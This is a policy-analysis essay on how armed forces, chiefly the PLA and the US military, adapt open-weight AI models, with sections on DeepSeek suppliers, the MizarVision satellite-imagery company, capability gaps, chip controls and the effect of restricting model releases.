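Private companies do much of the adaptation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that nearly three-quarters of 338 organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts were newer suppliers with no stated ties to state ownership. Cheung and Lau found the same pattern in contracts for DeepSeek tools. A company can start from the same free weights as a state laboratory, so it needs engineers and security clearance more than a model of its own.

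The strongest claim that the PLA has an intelligence tool comes from one of these suppliers, the Beijing data company TRS. In its 2024 annual report, TRS says it developed a model for open-source intelligence from a general model based on DeepSeek. It lists customers including several defence departments, the PLA's National Defense University and its National University of Defense Technology. By 11 March 2025, less than two months after R1 came out, TRS had also added R1 to its products.

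That is fast compared with the nearly nine months between Gemini's arrival on the Pentagon's unclassified portal and ChatGPT's, but the two periods measure different things. TRS's date is when it announced that a product contained the new model, while the Pentagon's is when staff could use ChatGPT on an approved network. Nobody has published when a PLA intelligence unit began using R1 or how well it worked there. Two of the three named kinds of customer may also be using TRS's model for teaching or research.

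Outside intelligence work, Norinco unveiled the P60 in February 2025, a combat-support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling shows that a prototype exists, but the reports do not say that troops have it. The House committees, which had access to 21 more months of tenders and to classified briefings, did not publicly identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

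PLA researchers also disagree about how useful the model is. Cheung and Lau describe studies that praise DeepSeek's low computing needs and others that report unstable answers, overly aggressive target assignment and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Experts at an army academy considered R1 too large for small vehicles and recommended V3 as more compact. R1 is built on V3 and has the same number of parameters, so either those experts meant a smaller derived model or they did not know the models well. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent", which fits the public record better than any claim of widespread use.

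### MizarVision

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, makes the best-known Chinese product in this field. It buys commercial satellite images, uses AI to find and label military equipment in them, and publishes the results. It is not part of the PLA, though the Chinese government owns about 5.5% of it. On 26 February 2026, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it posted labelled images of American F-22 fighters at Ovda Air Base in Israel. During the war it also posted the positions of aircraft carriers, tankers, radar planes and missile-defence batteries.

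Aleena Saif Ullah, a researcher at the University of the Punjab, argues in Asia Times that such software has cut the time between a satellite pass and a usable intelligence product from days to hours. Ullah points out that Iranian attacks repeatedly struck Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia after MizarVision had published the positions of radar planes there. One of those planes was destroyed. Public evidence does not show whether the images guided the attacks. Iran already knew where the base was and could have learned which aircraft were there from its own sources or other commercial images.

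No independent measurement of MizarVision's accuracy appears to be public. Outsiders can check individual posts, but the company chooses what to post, so a run of correct images is a poor guide to how many detections it discarded or missed. MizarVision also works under favourable conditions, since large aircraft on the tarmac of a known airbase are easy to find and false alarms are a much smaller problem there than in a search of a whole province. Success at airbases would not show that the same software could find a missile launcher in woodland.

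It is also unclear whether MizarVision uses a foundation model. Ullah describes proprietary AI that detects and classifies objects, which could be a set of specialised detectors like Maven's. The case is evidence that commercial imagery and modest software can produce military intelligence quickly, but weaker evidence that open-weight models have made this possible.

On 8 May 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision and other organisations, accusing them of giving Iran assistance related to the supply, manufacture, maintenance or use of arms. The accusation is broad enough to cover satellite images, but it doesn't establish that a particular strike relied on them. Sanctions may make it harder for MizarVision to buy images from Western suppliers. They cannot affect software it already has, and the United States has no power to withhold images taken by other countries'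 satellites.

### Open models in the US military

Like the PLA, American forces have used open-weight models because they can run them on networks that a supplier's cloud does not reach. The Army used T0 in a classified experiment in 2022 and later trained TRACLM. EdgeRunner AI built its offline military model on gpt-oss-20b within months of that model's release in August 2025. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) mentions a WIRED article on the strong interest in gpt-oss among the US military and its contractors. Maven's developers can also choose open-weight models.

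CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that the Pentagon should want a healthy supply of open models. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies may survive in the market, but open weights let smaller firms compete for defence work without paying to train one. They also let the Pentagon hire a different firm to maintain a system, because any contractor can examine and retrain the model. CSIS compares this with the Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft, when the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower, from a company that would not provide all the technical data needed for maintenance.

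The third advantage is security. A force can run an open model on its own servers without having to certify the developer, and outside researchers can look for flaws in the model. The fourth is that users can adapt open models to jobs that large suppliers neglect, including matching questions to documents in retrieval.

The removal of Claude greatly strengthened the maintenance argument. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon could have kept the model and paid another company to retrain it, and Anthropic's contract terms would have mattered far less. The security argument is weaker, because an enemy can examine the same weights for flaws and practise attacks on an exact copy. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and gives no figures for the money or time that open models would save.

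The largest difficulty for American users is the limit on which open models they may use. The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", according to TechSpot, and the House committees want Chinese models kept out of all federal contract work. They also found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. An American unit that wants to control its own model may therefore have to accept a weaker one.

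A ban is also hard to apply, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. A contractor could supply one of these without the buyer knowing its origin.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this lag is a reasonable guide to the gap between open and closed models. In February 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters that scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular programming tests, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

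The House committees say that nobody should still assume a safe six-month gap in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that an American developer judged in September 2026 to be comparable to Mythos Preview at building software attacks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and American developers had released stronger models in the meantime.

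For intelligence work, the gap between open and closed models depends more on the task than on the date. On RRS-10K, the test led by researchers at a Chinese military university, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B was better than GPT-5.4 at naming the type of military site but far worse at telling whether an object was present. A force limited to open models would therefore perform much worse on some tasks but no worse on others.

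### What users with the weights still need

Some open-weight models run on modest hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* reports that the larger gpt-oss model runs on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The Brazilian Air Force's pilot project ran on a laptop-class processor. The strongest open models are far bigger. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, holding a single copy in memory takes nine 80-gigabyte chips, and serving thousands of analysts takes many copies.

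PLA units are looking for such chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe a research laboratory that asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The laboratory wanted to use them, with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to model how objects appear in infrared and to radar-like sensors. At two bytes per parameter, the two models need about 204 gigabytes of memory, which three H100s can provide, so the laboratory probably planned to train the models further or run many copies at once.

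The request does not show that the laboratory got the chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, so parts of the PLA evidently prefer it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and many tenders do require Chinese technology. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the larger winners of PLA contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors.

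Chip controls probably do more to slow the companies that train China's leading models than the analysts who use the finished ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in April 2026 that China still cannot make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it needs. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA relies on models from civilian laboratories, so slowing those laboratories slows the PLA. Their argument is sound, but the delay reaches military users only with the next generation of models, because controls cannot remove a model that the PLA has already downloaded.

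Imagery is easier to buy than it used to be, as MizarVision shows, but labels are still scarce. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2023 that China had too little text on defence technology to train specialised models, and that secrecy made it hard to use the most relevant material. Radar images are scarcer still. Open weights do not solve these problems and may make them more noticeable, since every force now starts from similar models and differs mainly in the data it can add.

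Preparing that data and judging the results requires trained staff. Haver argues that the benefit to the PLA depends on whether it can assess its own experiments accurately. Officers who mistake a failed trial for a success may use a model for tasks it does badly. Chinese developers also have to make their models conform to Communist Party ideology, and Haver warns that this could make intelligence analysis less objective. An American or European user of the same weights would have to find and correct that bias.

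### Whether restricting releases would slow military users

CSIS describes proposals to limit open releases through export controls, developer licences and liability rules. Supporters argue that published weights help hostile states improve their own AI, and three Chinese cases provide some evidence for this. PLA researchers built ChatBIT on Llama. The National University of Defense Technology used two Llama models in its satellite patent application. DataExa, a PLA supplier, listed Llama among the models on the platform it used to develop a military model. A ban on releasing Llama would have forced these teams to use something else in 2023 and 2024.

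Closed models also give a military user less than open-weight models do. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In one paper, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit said outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. With GPT-3.5's weights, they could have skipped distillation and kept all of the model's abilities, whereas distilled models usually inherit only some of them.

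Opponents reply that military users can switch to another open model. After DeepSeek released R1, PLA tenders named it far more often than other Chinese models, and the American models that featured in earlier papers became much less important. Before 2025, CSIS asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if the United States withdrew from the market. Chinese models have since taken the lead in open weights even though the United States did not withdraw, and American law cannot stop their developers from publishing.

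Withholding weights does not fully protect a closed model. Toner (2026), of CSET, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. Those companies then publish their own open-weight models. The Trump administration has made a similar allegation about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Moonshot denies it.

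How long a restriction would delay a military user depends on the next-best model that user can get. If the best available substitute is seven months behind, withholding a model sets the user back by at most about seven months, and less if distillation closes part of the gap. A new American ban on open releases would barely delay the PLA, because the best open models are already Chinese. Keeping the strongest American models closed, as their developers do now, still delays the PLA by some months.

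Armed forces without a strong AI industry of their own depend on what other countries choose to publish. If the United States restricted its open models, many would presumably turn to Chinese ones. China could cut off that supply too, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would slow these forces without affecting the PLA, although they would still have any models they had already downloaded.
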